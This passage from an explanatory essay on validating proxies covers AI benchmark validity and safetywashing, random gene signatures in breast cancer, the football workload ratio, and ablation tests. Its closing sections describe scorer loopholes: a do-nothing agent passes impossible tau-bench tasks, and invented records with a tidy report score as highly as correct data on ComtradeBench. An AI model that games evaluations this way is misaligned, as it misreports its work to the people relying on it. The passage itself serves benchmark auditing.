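The last interpretation can be wrong. Suppose a developer builds the first good benchmark for an ability unrelated to the existing benchmarks. It fails both tests because there are no other benchmarks of that ability for it to form a factor with, and the existing benchmarks can't predict it however the developer summarises them. A benchmark that gave random scores would also fail both. Zhu acknowledges that the predictive test needs other benchmarks of the same ability and that a benchmark for a new ability has to be checked against an outside criterion. Before that, the developer can check how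 reliable the new benchmark is and how well the mean predicts it. If it is reliable and the mean predicts it badly, it measures something else, though not necessarily the ability in its name.

Passing only the predictive test also does little to set a benchmark apart. Under ridge regression, the three factors predicted scores better than the mean did for 11 of the 12 benchmarks Zhu already had, although the evidence was weak for some of the 11.

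### Benchmarks with the same name

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) started from what developers say their benchmarks measure. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and labelled each benchmark with a concept, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the best models from the average ones and four on which answer formatting seemed to distort the rankings. They then calculated the rank correlation across models for every pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks.

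The researchers then applied Campbell and Fiske's comparison, using benchmark labels in place of traits. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlated about as strongly across the two labels as within each, so they showed convergent validity but not discriminant validity. Of the four capability concepts, only summarisation was distinct from the others.

Desai and colleagues then looked at individual answers, using a model from item response theory:

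probability of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

For each pair of benchmarks, researchers fitted two versions of a statistical model that assigns each question a difficulty. One version gave each AI model a single ability, and the other gave it a separate ability for each benchmark. The researchers then compared how well the two versions predicted held-out answers, using the area under the curve (AUC). Separate abilities raised the AUC by an average of .016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks, .002 for pairs of knowledge benchmarks and .011 for mixed pairs. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct abilities, the mixed pairs should have gained the most, but the reasoning pairs gained more.

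The method can detect a difference between abilities. A model scores well on refusal benchmarks by turning down harmful requests, and on over-refusal benchmarks by answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, and modeling the two as separate abilities raised the area under the curve by .062. But this was an easy case, because a single ability can't represent scores that move in opposite directions.

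The choice of models may have made reasoning and knowledge look more alike than they are. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, and pooling weak and strong models inflates correlations. Desai and colleagues didn't remove the general factor, but they suggest that later studies do so. Their result gives a buyer little reason to consult both kinds of benchmark when choosing from such a varied group, but it doesn't show whether reasoning and knowledge scores would still correlate among models of similar overall strength.

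### Benchmarks with the same format

Benchmark scores can agree because they share a method, as the schoolchildren's ratings of courtesy and honesty did. This seems to happen with bias benchmarks. BBQ and DecodingTrust both include questions about gender and race. If they measured gender bias and racial bias, BBQ's gender score should agree more closely with DecodingTrust's gender score than with BBQ's race score. But among bias benchmarks in general, Desai and colleagues found that scores from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than scores for the same group of people from different benchmarks.

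They also compared multiple-choice questions, free answers that must match a set answer exactly, and free answers graded by a language model. They used the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks because each of these concepts had benchmarks in more than one format. Then they regressed the correlation between each pair of benchmarks on whether the two shared a concept and whether they shared a format. The coefficient was .275 for a shared format and .138 for a shared concept. For instance, one multiple-choice refusal benchmark ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like the refusal benchmarks graded by a language model.

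The coefficients depend on how the researchers define format. When they distinguished only between benchmarks graded by a language model and all others, the coefficient for format rose to .526 and the one for concept fell to −.058. Concept and format probably overlap in this set of benchmarks, which makes their effects hard to separate, but format was the stronger predictor under both definitions. A developer who validates a new benchmark against older ones for the same ability should therefore include some with a different format. Otherwise, a high correlation may only show that the same models are good at multiple-choice questions, or that the same kind of judge rates their answers highly.

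### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

If a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability, a company can train a larger model and present the higher score as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common such benchmarks were. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighted sum with the largest variance, which captured 70.8% of the total variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between this capability score and a range of safety measures, all scored so that higher meant safer.

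| Safety measure | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | .89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | .82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | .81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | .33 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the passage doesn't give the answer | −.37 |
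| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer the user prefers | −.67 |

Seven of 13 measures of alignment, ethics, bias, truthfulness, oversight and calibration had correlations above .60 with general capability. The average correlation between capability benchmarks was .675. Ren and colleagues report a correlation of .815 between the maths sections of the SAT and the ACT, another admissions test. QuALITY's correlation with general capability was higher than that.

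Ren and colleagues treat any correlation below .40 as low, including negative ones. This suits their purpose, because a company can't pass off a larger model as safer if its score goes down. But it is the wrong rule for deciding whether a benchmark measures something separate from capability, because a correlation of −.67 makes the sycophancy score as easy to predict from capability as a correlation of .67 would.

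Desai and colleagues therefore ignored the sign of the correlations when they tested whether individual benchmarks were mislabelled. Their relabelling statistic is a benchmark's average absolute correlation with benchmarks for some other concept, minus its average absolute correlation with the others that share its label. A positive value means the benchmark is closer to the other concept. They calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling whole families of models, since related models tend to have similar scores.

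They applied the test to BBQ-accuracy, the share of BBQ's questions that a model answers correctly. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be relying on a stereotype or may be reasoning badly, and both errors lower the accuracy score equally. BBQ-accuracy was closer to the reasoning benchmarks than to the other bias benchmarks, by .15 (95% interval .07 to .23). Ren and colleagues had found something similar for the BBQ questions whose passages do contain the answer. Scores on those questions correlated at .77 with capability. This matters because companies often report BBQ-accuracy as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

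DecodingTrust-Fair, which compares a model's income predictions across races and sexes, was more closely related to knowledge than to bias, by .14. The evidence for this is weaker than for BBQ-accuracy, although the figures are similar. Desai and colleagues tested BBQ-accuracy because an earlier factor analysis had linked it to reasoning, but they chose to test DecodingTrust-Fair against knowledge after seeing a strong correlation in the same data.

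OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, passed the test. It was much closer to the other over-refusal benchmarks than to those for reasoning, knowledge or comprehension, with statistics between −.62 and −.52. But the test does not adjust for format, so a shared scoring method may explain part of the margin.

A positive result doesn't always mean the benchmark is at fault. Bias benchmarks correlate poorly with one another, so one of them can easily correlate more strongly with another concept. Suppose a good bias benchmark correlates at .30 with reasoning, because models that reason well make fewer mistakes of every kind, and at only .15 with the other bias benchmarks, because those are bad. Its relabelling statistic would be .15, the same as BBQ-accuracy's. The gym question is important evidence because it shows how poor reasoning could lower the score of an unbiased model.

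### What theory predicts about the correlations

A strong correlation with general capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is invalid. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, reading scores would correlate strongly with arithmetic scores because both improve with age, but that wouldn't mean the reading test measures arithmetic. Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that researchers should first state how they expect an ability to relate to other abilities, and then check whether the benchmark scores match those expectations.

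As a starting point, he suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has three levels: narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Under this theory, reasoning should correlate with memory and other broad abilities. A high correlation between two benchmarks is therefore evidence against their measuring separate abilities only if it is higher than the theory allows. Most benchmark developers haven't stated a theory.

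If the scores don't fit the theory, either the benchmarks or the theory could be wrong. Some studies suggest that language models can be very good at reasoning and poor at working memory, although the two tend to go together in people. The correlations alone can't show whether the tests are bad or whether reasoning is related to other abilities differently in language models than in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers have only begun to validate them carefully.

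Adjusting for release date or size doesn't settle the question either, because newer and larger models often really are better. Suppose developers improved their models' reasoning steadily every month, and models released in the same month all reasoned equally well. Scores on a perfect test of reasoning would then track release date exactly, and adjusting for date would remove all the differences between models. Zhu accepts that the adjustment removes real progress. The adjusted scores help a buyer choose among models released at about the same time, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know whether AI systems had become better at reasoning.

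Weak correlations are just as ambiguous. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. The signs don't need to correlate for the total to be useful, because each covers a different part of the baby's condition. Desai and colleagues suggest that some safety concepts may also combine distinct parts, so they don't treat weak agreement among benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are bad. A model might approve loans fairly and still use stereotypes in stories. Good tests of these two behaviours would then give different results, and each would need validating against other tests of the same behaviour. If a company reported only the loan test as its bias score, buyers wouldn't learn whether the model uses stereotypes in stories.

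## Comparing a proxy with random and irrelevant measures

When almost every measure correlates with the outcome, as happens with AI benchmarks and with gene activity in breast cancer, a strong correlation is little evidence for any particular measure. A researcher can check whether a proxy does better than arbitrary measures by building some and testing them too. These are negative controls, measures for which the claimed relationship should be absent.

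### How to run the comparison

The controls should have the proxy's form but none of its rationale. If the proxy combines the activity of 50 genes, the researcher draws 50 genes at random, combines them in the same way and runs the same analysis on the same patients. After repeating this perhaps 1,000 times, the researcher reports where the proxy falls among the controls. If b of the m controls do at least as well as the proxy, the empirical p-value is

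p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

The formula adds 1 to both numbers to count the proxy as one more draw. If the proxy's rationale were worthless, the proxy would be equally likely to take any of the m + 1 ranks.

Suppose an AI developer picks 200 questions from a pool of 10,000 as a planning test, and scores on it correlate at .85 with success on long projects across 30 independent models. The ordinary p-value is below one in ten million. But if 400 of 1,000 random sets of 200 questions correlate at .85 or more, the empirical p-value is 401/1,001, or .40, and choosing planning questions has made no detectable difference.

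The ordinary p-value is so small because it is calculated on the assumption that the score and the outcome are unrelated. That assumption is false for nearly every set of questions in the pool, because more capable models do better on almost any questions and on long projects. The developer therefore learns nothing about planning by rejecting it, and needs to test whether the planning questions predict success better than other questions do.

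Suppose 90% of gene signatures that reflect a real cause of a disease have p-values below .05. If only 5% of arbitrary signatures did too, a significant result would multiply the odds that a signature reflects a cause by 18. If 77% did, it would multiply them by only about 1.2.

The controls must also go through the same selection as the proxy. If the developer tried 20 versions of the planning test and kept the one that best predicted success, each control should be the best of 20 random sets. Otherwise the planning test has an unfair advantage. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use randomly initialised networks as controls for similar reasons.

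### Random genes and breast cancer survival

The 77% figure comes from Venet and colleagues, who ran this comparison for breast cancer. They started with three signatures that had no plausible connection with the disease. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, one from skin cells in different parts of the body, and one from the brains of mice that had lost fights with other mice.

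For each signature, the researchers calculated the weighted sum of its genes' activity that varied most among 295 Dutch patients. They split the patients into two groups at the median of this sum and compared how long the groups survived. All three signatures were significantly associated with survival.

To check that these weren't lucky choices, they tested 1,890 signatures from a public database that covers all of biomedical research. Of these, 67% were associated with survival at p < .05 and 23% at p < .00001. They then replaced each signature with the same number of randomly chosen genes. The random sets did slightly better, with 77% significant at p < .05 and 30% at p < .00001.

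They also collected 47 published breast cancer signatures and compared each with 1,000 random sets of the same size. In an ordinary test, 42 of the 47 were associated with survival. But 11 had a weaker association than the median random set, and about 60% failed to beat the best 5% of random sets. (The abstract counts 28 failures, while the text counts 18 successes, so one signature is unaccounted for.)

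If the published signatures had been no better than random genes, only two or three of the 47 would have reached the top 5%. As a group, they therefore predicted better than random genes. But some signatures were made up of genes chosen for their correlation with survival or with proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide. Outperforming random genes suggests that a signature predicts better, but doesn't by itself support a claim about stem cells or wound healing.

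The results varied with the patients and the outcome:

| Patients and outcome | Database signatures with p < .05 | Published signatures that beat 95% of random sets |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch cohort, survival | 67% | 40% |
| Dutch cohort, survival without recurrence | 56% | 35% |
| Another cohort, survival | 52% | 29% |
| Another cohort, survival without relapse | 45% | 31% |

A researcher therefore can't use 77% as a baseline for other data, and has to run the controls again on each new dataset.

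### Why large random sets predict so well

Single genes were significant 26% of the time, and random sets of more than 100 genes were significant over 90% of the time. The two largest published signatures had 714 and 1,345 genes, and all 1,000 random sets of each size were significant.

Combining genes makes a weak shared signal stronger. Suppose each gene correlates at c with proliferation, and the rest of its variation is unrelated to that of the other genes. The average of k such genes has a variance of c² from proliferation and (1 − c²)/k from everything else, so its correlation with proliferation is

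c / √(c² + (1 − c²)/k)

With c = .20, the correlation is .20 for one gene, .54 for the average of 10 and .90 for the average of 100. Some genes become less active as proliferation rises, but they can have negative weights in the weighted sum, so they needn't cancel out the others.

The controls need to be the same size as the proxy, because a signature of 500 genes would look impressive beside single genes even if someone had picked all 500 at random. The same applies to benchmarks, since a long test measures general capability more reliably than a short one.

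### Adjusting for proliferation

To test whether proliferation explained the results, Venet and colleagues built a proliferation index. They started with PCNA, a protein that helps cells copy their DNA and that pathologists often use to identify dividing cells. In samples from 36 healthy tissues, they found the 1% of genes (131 out of 13,077) whose activity correlated most strongly with that of PCNA. The index is the median activity of these genes. They chose the genes without using any data on tumours or survival, so overfitting can't explain the index's predictive power.

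They then predicted each gene's activity in the tumours from the index and kept only the prediction errors, plus a constant. After this adjustment, most published signatures had little association with survival, though a few were still strongly associated with it. Before the adjustment, signatures' correlation with the index accounted for about 90% of the variation in how strongly they were associated with survival.

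Any procedure that damages the data will weaken associations, so the adjustment needed its own control. Venet and colleagues shuffled the index values among the patients and repeated the whole procedure. The signatures' associations with survival didn't change with the shuffled values, so the procedure itself is unlikely to have destroyed them in the original adjustment.

But the shuffled index is a fairly weak control. With 295 patients, adjusting a gene's activity for the shuffled index removes only about 1/294 of its variance on average, while the real index removes much more from many genes. The shuffle can't show the effect of removing a different influence that many genes share. The close relationship between the index and the strength of the associations is better evidence that proliferation is responsible.

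Other researchers had tried to rule out proliferation by deleting genes known to be involved in cell division. Venet and colleagues tried this on a stem-cell signature, using three lists of such genes. The remaining genes were still much more closely related to the proliferation index than genes in general. Deletion fails because 58% of the genes measured correlated with the index, and most of those aren't on any list of cell-division genes. Similarly, deleting the arithmetic questions from a benchmark wouldn't stop its score from reflecting general capability.

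Venet and colleagues stress that they haven't shown that proliferation drives breast cancer. The signatures may still be useful to doctors, since a signature can predict an outcome accurately without explaining it. Venet and colleagues also mention tumours in which immune genes predict the outcome independently of proliferation, so a signature that fails in a mixed group of patients might still work in one type of tumour.

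### Replies to the breast cancer study

An earlier study, *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, had already found the same confounder without using random sets. It identified 524 genes associated with survival after a strict correction for multiple tests, and the activity of 71% of them closely followed that of proliferation genes. Ng, Weigelt and colleagues (2012), in *Prognostic signatures in breast cancer*, accepted Venet and colleagues' argument and added that almost any large collection of genes will contain many related to proliferation.

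*Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* (2019) reached a different conclusion about the published signatures. It shuffled the outcomes among the patients 1,000 times and compared each signature's real p-value with those from the shuffled data. By this test, 40 of 48 published signatures were significant.

But shuffling the outcomes breaks every link between genes and survival, including the link through proliferation, so it tests the same hypothesis as the ordinary p-value, that the signature and survival are unrelated. The paper reports that most random signatures failed its test, but it also corrected the p-values for multiple comparisons. The correction sets a stricter threshold but doesn't test whether a signature predicts survival better than random genes do. To test that, a researcher has to shuffle or redraw the genes and leave the patients' outcomes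 unchanged.

Another common check is to look for overlap. *Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks* compared its 147 pairs of prognostic genes with the proliferation index and found that only one pair included a gene from it. But thousands of genes outside the index also reflect proliferation, so the small overlap doesn't rule out that the pairs do too. Comparing the pairs' predictions with those of random pairs would be a better check.

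Manjang, Tripathi and colleagues used stricter controls in *Prognostic gene expression signatures of breast cancer are lacking a sensible biological meaning* (2021). A random set may include genes with the same function as the signature's, so they removed the signature's genes and all genes with related biological functions. From the remaining genes, they could still build a very large number of sets that predicted survival just as well.

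They conclude that none of the signatures they studied has a sensible biological interpretation, which goes a little too far. If a mechanism did drive the disease, it would probably change the activity of many other genes, and sets of those genes could predict survival too. The substitutes show that predicting survival is no evidence for a particular mechanism, but other evidence, such as an experiment on the mechanism, could still support it.

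### The workload ratio in football

In sport, a similar comparison cast doubt on the acute:chronic workload ratio, a popular proxy for injury risk. The acute load is a player's training load over the past week, and the chronic load is their average weekly load over the past four weeks. A player with an acute load of 2,000 and a chronic load of 1,600 has a ratio of 1.25. The theory is that chronic load represents fitness, so a player with a high ratio is doing more than their body is prepared for.

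Impellizzeri, Woodcock and colleagues (2020), in *What Role Do Chronic Workloads Play in the Acute to Chronic Workload Ratio?*, reanalysed data on 34 players at a club in Serie A, Italy's top football league. Over three seasons, the players had 70 non-contact injuries in 1,919 player-weeks. The club calculated each session's load by multiplying its length in minutes by the player's rating of effort on a ten-point scale, so a 90-minute session rated 6 counted as 540.

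The odds ratio for injury was 2.45 (95% interval 1.28 to 4.71) for each one-unit increase in the workload ratio. Under the theory that chronic load matters, replacing it with a meaningless number should remove the association. Impellizzeri and colleagues first divided every player's acute load by 1,510, the average chronic load in the sample. The odds ratio was still 1.95 (1.08 to 3.52), although this measure contains no information about anyone's fitness.

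They then divided each acute load by a random number. Twenty-five sets of random numbers with the same mean and standard deviation as the real chronic loads gave odds ratios from 1.16 to 2.07. When the standard deviation was half as large, 20 sets gave odds ratios from 1.41 to 2.70.

### Odds ratios that depend on the unit

None of the 25 matched sets reached the real odds ratio of 2.45, so the workload ratio seems to have passed the test, with an empirical p-value of 1/26, or .04. But an odds ratio describes the effect of a one-unit increase, and one unit means different things in different versions of the measure. If β is the change in the log odds of injury for each unit of acute load, dividing the load by a constant d gives an odds ratio of

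e^(βd)

In these data, β is about .00044. The odds ratio can therefore be made almost as large as anyone likes:

| Every acute load divided by | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.25 | 1.03–1.52 |
| 1,000 | 1.56 | 1.05–2.30 |
| 1,510 | 1.95 | 1.08–3.52 |
| 2,000 | 2.42 | 1.10–5.30 |
| 2,500 | 3.02 | 1.13–8.03 |

All five rows describe the same model. The p-value is .027 in every row, and each player's predicted risk in a given week is also the same across rows. The rows differ in the way that a distance in metres differs from the same distance in kilometres.

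A fairer comparison uses the odds ratio for an increase of one standard deviation, which is .270 for the workload ratio and 442 for acute load. The odds ratios are then 1.27 (1.07 to 1.52) for the workload ratio and 1.22 (1.02 to 1.45) for acute load alone, so most of the gap between 2.45 and 1.95 disappears.

The same correction also changes the results for the random divisors. Dividing by unrelated random numbers raises the standard deviation of the result to roughly .36, by a standard approximation. The largest odds ratio from the 25 matched sets, 2.07, then becomes about 1.3 per standard deviation, as large as the real proxy's. Controls therefore have to be on the same scale as the proxy before they are ranked against it.

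The c-statistic avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the predictions. Guessing would give .50, and the c-statistic was .574 for the workload ratio and .544 for acute load alone. With 70 injuries, the standard error of a c-statistic near .50 is about .035, even if all the player-weeks are independent. Both measures are poor at identifying who will be injured. Impellizzeri and colleagues also calculated these figures on the same data they used to fit the models.

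### Whether chronic load matters at all

Impellizzeri and colleagues' controls show that a significant odds ratio for the workload ratio is not evidence that chronic load matters, because acute load alone can produce one. They conclude that their results disprove the theory behind the ratio, but it is harder to show that chronic load has no effect.

The logarithm of a ratio is the logarithm of the top minus the logarithm of the bottom. If injury risk depended on the ratio of acute to chronic workload, a model with separate terms for the logarithms of the two loads should have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign. Impellizzeri and colleagues fitted this model and found coefficients of 1.16 for acute load and −1.01 for chronic load. These are nearly equal and opposite, but the 95% interval for chronic load runs from about −2.5 to 0.5, so the data are also compatible with chronic load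 having no effect.

Separate terms test the theory better than a ratio because they let the analyst see whether chronic load contributes anything. *A new statistical approach to training load and injury risk* also proposes separating the two loads, and notes that the ratio can't handle a chronic load of zero.

### The correlation built into the ratio

The usual chronic load includes the current week, so acute and chronic load will correlate even if a player's weeks are unrelated. Suppose the four weekly loads are independent and each has variance σ². The chronic load is their average:

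C = (W₁ + W₂ + W₃ + A)/4

The acute load A has a covariance of σ²/4 with C, because A makes up a quarter of C and is unrelated to the rest. The variance of C is 4σ²/16, or σ²/4, so its standard deviation is σ/2. The correlation between A and C is therefore

(σ²/4) / (σ × σ/2) = 1/2

With an average over k weeks, the correlation would be 1/√k.

Lolli, Batterham and colleagues confirmed this by simulation in *Mathematical coupling causes spurious correlation within the conventional acute-to-chronic workload ratio calculations*. They used figures from elite Australian footballers to generate four independent weeks of high-speed running for 1,000 imaginary players. Acute and chronic load correlated at .52. When they left the current week out of the chronic load, the correlation fell to .01.

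This built-in correlation makes the workload ratio less variable, because a heavy week raises both the numerator and the denominator. The same difference between players then covers fewer units of the ratio, so the odds ratio per unit is larger, even though the correlation doesn't create an association with injury.

Lolli and colleagues recommend leaving the current week out of the chronic load. In one of their examples, a player runs 2,375 metres at high speed this week after averaging 1,393 metres a week over the previous three. The ratio of this week's load to the chronic load is 1.45 if the chronic load includes the current week and 1.71 if it doesn't.

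Leaving out the current week doesn't change how the ratio ranks players. If u is the ratio without the current week, the ratio with it is 4u/(3 + u), which always rises as u rises. The two versions therefore have the same c-statistic when used alone to rank injury risk. The change does matter to a coach who uses a fixed danger threshold, because a ratio of 1.5 with the current week included becomes 1.8 without it.

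### The defence of the workload ratio

Hulin and Gabbett, who helped to popularise the ratio, had replied to earlier criticism in *Indeed association does not equal prediction* before Impellizzeri and colleagues published their controls. They regret having used the words "predict" and "predictive" in the titles of their studies. They say they meant the ratio to be used only alongside other information, and that 1.5 isn't a magical boundary at which training should stop. Gabbett declares that he works as a consultant to sports teams and other organisations.

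This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the ratio predicts individual injuries badly, but it doesn't address the results from constant and random divisors. A coach who uses the ratio as one input among ten still needs to know whether it provides any information that acute load doesn't, and that requires a test of incremental validity.

Newer evidence doesn't settle this either. *Acute:chronic workload ratio and load management for team sports* (Ding, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 studies covering 797 athletes. Higher ratios were associated with more injuries, with a standardised effect of .35 (95% interval .16 to .54), though results differed greatly between studies. It recommends using the ratio to flag players for a closer look, not as a stand-alone predictor.

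To combine the studies, Ding and colleagues converted odds ratios into standardised differences. The usual conversion multiplies the log odds ratio by √3/π, which makes sense when the odds ratio compares two groups. If the odds ratio describes a one-unit increase in the workload ratio, the result depends on the size of the unit. For the Italian players, the conversion turns an odds ratio of 2.45 into a standardised difference of .49, but the average workload ratio of injured players was only .26 standard deviations above that of uninjured players. Any pooled study that reported odds ratios per unit could have distorted the combined average in this way.

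Ding and colleagues also warn that an injury may affect the ratio before diagnosis. A player with a sore hamstring may train less, which changes the acute load and later the chronic load. A randomised trial of load management is therefore more informative about prevention than another observational study.

### Outcomes the proxy should not predict

Researchers can also test the same proxy against a negative-control outcome, which the suspected confounder affects but the target doesn't. If the proxy predicts this outcome as strongly as it predicts the outcome of interest, the confounder is probably responsible for much of the original correlation.

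Suppose a blood marker is meant to measure heart damage, but a critic suspects it mostly reflects heavy drinking. Deaths in road accidents would be a useful control outcome, because drinking causes many of them and heart damage causes few. If the marker predicts these accidental deaths about as well as it predicts deaths from heart disease, the critic is probably right.

If the marker doesn't seem to predict road deaths, the researcher should check whether there were enough road deaths to tell. The standard error of a log hazard ratio per standard deviation is about 1/√d, where d is the number of deaths. With 10 road deaths, an estimated hazard ratio of exactly 1 would have a 95% interval from about .54 to 1.86, so the marker could still be strongly related to road deaths. With 400, the interval would run from .91 to 1.10.

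For AI benchmarks, it is hard to find an outcome that general capability affects but the target ability doesn't. A developer with a planning benchmark could compare how well it predicts success on long projects with how well it predicts accuracy on trivia questions. The benchmark will probably predict both, so the useful figure is the difference between the two correlations. The developer would also need to allow for differences in reliability, since success on a few long projects is much noisier than accuracy on thousands of trivia questions.

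Contact injuries could serve as a control outcome of this kind for the workload ratio. If a high ratio means that a player's body is unprepared, the ratio should predict muscle strains and other non-contact injuries better than injuries from collisions, which depend heavily on opponents. But in Ding and colleagues' analysis, the standardised effect was .55 (.33 to .78) for non-contact injuries and .54 (.40 to .67) for contact injuries.

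Playing time is one possible explanation. A player who appears in three matches in a week has a high acute load and more chances to be injured, with or without a collision. But tired players may also be slower to avoid a tackle, in which case contact injuries aren't a clean control. Ding and colleagues didn't design the comparison as a negative control. A better test would follow both kinds of injury in the same players and adjust for the hours they played.

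## Removing the information or ability a test is meant to need

Besides comparing a proxy with random measures, a researcher can remove the information or ability the test is meant to need and leave the rest of the test unchanged. If a teacher removes the passage from a reading comprehension exam and pupils still answer 60% of the questions correctly, they can't have earned those marks by understanding the passage. Removing a component and repeating the measurement is called an ablation. Ablations are convenient for AI evaluators because they require neither an outcome to predict nor a large sample of models. An evaluator can test a single model twice on the same questions, with and without the component.

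If completely removing the information or ability a test is meant to need doesn't lower the score, the score doesn't measure that information or ability. A fall in the score is weaker evidence that the score does measure it, because the removal may have confused the test-taker or damaged something else.

Lucky guesses survive any removal, so the evaluator has to allow for chance. If someone knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses the rest with probability c of being right, the expected score is k + (1 − k)c. Rearranging gives

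k = (score − c)/(1 − c)

If the exam had four options per question, 60% without the passage would be equivalent to knowing 47% of the answers.

### Answer choices without the question

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option in multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the questions. They used a benchmark's own training set if the benchmark had one, and otherwise a random half of the test. They measured accuracy on questions left out of training. The last column of the table shows the result of the formula above.

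| Benchmark | Chance | Accuracy from the choices alone | Equivalent share of answers known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% | 46% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% | 66% |

For MMMU-Pro, the model saw neither the question nor the image.

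Wrong options often differ from right ones in style, so a model can sometimes rule them out by style alone. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which raised the number of options per question from four to ten. A model that learned to spot all six additions would again be choosing among four, so the additions would not make the test harder for it.

Filtering out the bad questions is also difficult. Other researchers built GoldenSwag as a cleaned-up subset of an older benchmark, HellaSwag. Models that are simply prompted with the choices do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the model Chandak and colleagues trained did better, scoring 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

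The main objection is that a shortcut can exist without models using it. Before the extra training, Qwen3-4B got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the choices alone, so it learned much of the shortcut from that training. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model that sees the question may ignore the shortcut. The 41% therefore describes the test's options, and it would be wrong to subtract it from another model's score.

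In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 replies that developers will train their models to score well on any popular benchmark, and that training tends to raise scores in the easiest way available. Some models may then use the shortcut more than others, which would distort the ranking. This is a good reason to remove the shortcut before releasing a benchmark, but it isn't evidence that models have already used it.

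An evaluator can test whether the answer options help a particular model by removing them and keeping the question. Chandak and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition problems whose free-form answers a program can check. They measured each scoring method's agreement with the program on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Multiple-choice scoring scored .26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but didn't give the right answer when the options were removed. When a small language model compared free-form answers with a reference answer, agreement was .97.

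So the options helped a lot, though not necessarily through the shortcut. A model can also read the question and try each option, which takes some mathematical ability but less than solving the problem.

### Image questions without the image

*MIRAGE* (2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks that use images or video, then repeated the tests without the visual input. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without it, and medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer this way.

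The share of accuracy a model keeps when the images are removed includes lucky guesses. On four-option questions, a model that scores 60% with the images and 45% without them keeps 75% of its accuracy, but only 57% of its accuracy above the 25% expected by chance.

Chance causes more trouble if an evaluator rejects every question that at least one of several models answers correctly without the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave five models 4,751 questions without their images, and at least one model was right on 46.1% of them. The result looks different when the questions are split by format:

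| Format | Questions that at least one model got right | Expected if all five guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 61.0% | 69.9% |
| Yes or no | 86.2% | 96.9% |
| Other open-ended | 17.5% | No fixed chance level |

Five random guesses at a yes/no question will include at least one correct answer 1 − 0.5⁵ = 96.9% of the time. The models did worse than that, possibly because they sometimes declined to answer. Applying the rule would throw out most of the yes/no questions for no good reason. The 17.5% for open-ended questions is more informative, since a model is unlikely to guess those answers.

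Scores on some benchmarks fall sharply when the needed information is removed. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered 40% to 69% of the basic questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. The drop shows that models need the image to answer the questions, but it doesn't show which visual ability they need. A model might answer many of them just by reading text in the picture. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, tests models without the image and also without the question.

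### Agents that do nothing

Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. To remove the ability being tested, an evaluator can submit an agent that does nothing or always gives the same reply.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that returned empty responses on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customers' requests. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The benchmark counts these tasks as successes if the agent leaves the booking database unchanged. The empty-response agent therefore scored 38%, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

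The GPT-4o agent's 35% score doesn't show how many of the possible tasks it completed. The agent could have failed all of them and passed almost all the impossible ones, or completed 56% of them and wrongly changed the database in every impossible one. Separate scores for the two kinds of task would show which is closer to the truth.

Fixed replies can also expose a lenient judge. Some tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, have "N/A" as the right answer, and Zhu and colleagues found that the language model judging these tasks accepts an empty reply.

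ComtradeBench is an even clearer case. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) audited it after its leaderboard was public. The benchmark requires an agent to download many pages of trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the rest. Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

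The researchers also gave the scorer three prepared submissions. The F1 score in the table combines the share of submitted records that are correct with the share of correct records that the agent submitted.

| Submission | Benchmark's score | F1 against the true records |
|---|---|---|
| Correct records | .987 | 1 |
| Invented records with a consistent report | .987 | 0 |
| No records, with a tidy report | .648 | 0 |

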